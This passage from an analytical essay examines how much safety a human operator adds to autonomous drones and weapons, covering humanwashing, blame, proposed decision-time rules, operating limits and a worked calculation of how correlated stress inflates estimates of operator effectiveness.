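The measures at the top work even when nobody is paying attention, while those at the bottom depend on a person noticing, remembering and acting every time. Under the standard, developers should avoid using the fifth kind alone for hazards that could kill people or cause severe injury. Boeing reversed this order with MCAS by relying on pilots instead of a second sensor.

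The same standard also gives developers a reason to rely on people. It classifies software by how much control the software has over a hazard, and it generally requires less rigorous analysis and testing when a person or an independent device can step in before harm occurs. A developer who overestimates the operator may therefore test the software less, leaving both the operator and the software less reliable than assumed. Before accepting the lower category, a reviewer should ask for evidence that operators do step in.

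There is some reason to doubt that human operators help at all. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies of people making decisions with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was the better of the two and raised it where the people were.

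This evidence applies only loosely to someone supervising a drone, because a study of average accuracy reveals little about the rare, dangerous failures a supervisor is there to catch. But it does suggest that an operator can also cause harm. Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 1,000 encounters, and the operator catches 80 per cent of those failures. If the operator also causes harm by stepping in needlessly in one of every 1,000 encounters that were going well, the total rises from 1 harmful event per 1,000 encounters to about 1.2. As the machine fails less often, the operator must also cause less harm to remain an improvement.

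### Who takes the blame

Some critics think the operator's main function is to be held responsible when something goes wrong. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame to protect the machine and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea rather well. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the job.

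Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which they say companies and officials use to reassure people without showing what the human achieves. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. Humanwashing can benefit an organisation because European data protection law gives people some of their rights only when a decision is "based solely on automated processing". Adding a person to the process can remove those rights, even if the person changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues also quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

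As a remedy, they propose asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Those are good questions for any safety case, but the paper relies on other people's studies and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. They focus mainly on systems that make decisions about people, and accept that remote control of a robot involves a real loop, in which the machine reports to the operator and the operator sends instructions back. A drone operator with a working link and a stop button is in a better position than a clerk who signs off a computer's decisions.

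Blame is also a separate matter from safety, because an operator can prevent many accidents and still take too much of the blame for the rest. The Uber operator should have been watching the road, but a fairer investigation would first establish whether the operator had the information, time, practice and authority to prevent the accident. If the operator lacked any of these, responsibility should move to whoever designed the job. Hawley objected to reprimanding the Patriot tactical director on similar grounds.

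### Would five seconds help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when time is short. It wants Congress to guarantee the operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages a target. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. ARI supports the figure with research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, and concludes that people can't grasp even the basics of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven.

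The rule would prevent the most mechanical approvals, but five seconds is very little time. The hypothetical drone operator needed 11 seconds to deal with a collision warning, and ARI writes that when a crew has ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. More time doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the captain of the Vincennes had over three minutes and still made the wrong one. The exemption would also probably cover Patriot, the source of much of the group's evidence.

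ARI concedes that operators also need training, a clear display and a command culture in which questioning the machine is expected. Its other proposal, which looks more useful, would require suppliers to document an AI system's known failure modes and appropriate uses before they got a contract. Instructors need that information to write a course, and commanders to decide where the system may operate.

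### What the operating concept can do

Procedures and training rank low, but an operating concept can rank higher, depending on how the service enforces it. If the search service never flies where there are wires, its drones can't hit any and no operator has to notice them, which puts this limit at the top of the ranking. Software that keeps the drone out of areas mapped as having wires removes the hazard as long as the map is right. A handbook rule to stay away from wires is a procedure, and sooner or later someone in a hurry will forget it.

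Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea to weapons, which must complete an engagement within the time and area their operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or request further instructions. Such limits suit learned systems particularly well, because nobody can list all the ways these systems fail, but people can often say where the developers tested them. ARI says that Maven, the American military's image-analysis software, was at first trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added images from there. An operating concept that allowed Maven only on terrain like that in its training images would have ruled out that use in advance, without analysts having to spot the errors.

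The limits also rule out anything useful the machine could have done outside them. If the search service grounds its drones in fog, they can't crash in it, but they also can't find a hiker lost in it. Military planners face this problem when an enemy jams their radio links. ARI calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a weapon that needs permission becomes useless when its link fails. A mistake is also hardest to stop when the link is down.

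Some tasks may need a person no matter how the system's use is limited. Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a soldier on a city street has to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and that AI can't replace this judgement. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

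His own example only partly supports his argument. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to shoot at a position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was there. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgement failed under stress, and he thinks a computer that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped. That is a good argument for having a person decide while a machine checks, but a weaker one for having a person watch while a machine decides. The open sky is also less simple than he suggests, as the shootdowns of the Tornado and F/A-18 show.

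Testing is the way to find out whether AI can match a soldier's judgement, and the answer may change as models improve. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions in the Senate bill, makes a moral argument for keeping an operator. NOTUS quotes her as saying that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". On that view, a person should decide even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, so the argument can't be counted in a safety case as a reduction in accidents.

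### Working out the credit

For a safety case, the useful quantity is the share of dangerous failures that the operator stops. It is easy to get wrong, because the conditions that make the machine fail often make the operator worse too. These figures are illustrative:

| | Calm hours | Stressful hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating time | 95% | 5% |
| Machine failures per hour | 0.001 | 0.01 |
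| Failures the operator misses | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful failures per hour | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

An engineer in a hurry might average the machine's failure rate over all hours, which gives 0.00145 an hour, and the operator's miss rate, which gives 12 per cent. Multiplying the two gives

*0.00145 × 0.12 ≈ 0.00017 harmful failures an hour,*

or one in about 5,700 hours. The correct method is to work out the harm in each kind of hour first, and then average:

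*0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00035 harmful failures an hour,*

or one in about 2,900 hours. The true rate is twice the first estimate.

Multiplying the averages treats the machine and the operator as independent barriers, as if the operator's bad hours fell at random among the machine's. But fog, jamming or an attack can degrade both at once. The stressful hours make up a twentieth of the time and cause 72 per cent of the harm. In statistical terms, the first estimate leaves out the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

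*true rate = product of the averages + covariance*

Here the covariance is another 0.00017, as large as the estimate itself.

The mistake overstates how much safety the operator adds. With nobody watching, all 0.00145 failures an hour would cause harm. By the first calculation, the operator reduces that rate about eightfold, but the true reduction is about fourfold. A trial can produce the same error if testers spread staged failures evenly over the operating hours. Crews will miss 12 per cent of the failures in such a trial but 24 per cent in real use, because about a third of real failures come in the stressful hours.

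The same figures show what different remedies would achieve:

| Change | Harmful failures per 10,000 scheduled hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Ordinary practice cuts misses in calm hours from 10% to 5% | 2.98 |
| Stress exposure training cuts misses in stressful hours from 50% to 30% | 2.45 |
| Better design halves the machine's failure rate in all hours | 1.73 |
| The service stops operating in stressful hours | 0.95 |

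In this example, making operators twice as good in calm conditions helps less than a smaller improvement under stress. A better machine helps more than either kind of training, as the ranking in MIL-STD-882E would suggest, and limiting use helps most. But the table leaves out the harm from not operating, and for a rescue service the stressful hours may be when people most need to be found.

If stressful hours take up 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, the true rate rises from 0.00035 to 0.00059. But stress can also improve operators' performance. People who watch a reliable machine for hours may miss half its failures in calm conditions, then become more alert when the weather worsens. If they missed 50 per cent in calm hours and only 10 per cent in stressful ones, multiplying the averages would give 0.00070, more than the true figure of about 0.00053. The service has to take measurements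 in both conditions to find out which case applies.

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. They commonly credit a trained operator who responds to an alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, and they require that the operator has ample time and that the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that failed. The drone service could likewise credit its operator in its safety case, with a separate figure for each condition. On the numbers above, it could claim a tenfold reduction in calm hours and a twofold reduction under stress, but it should claim none while the operator's link to the drone is down.
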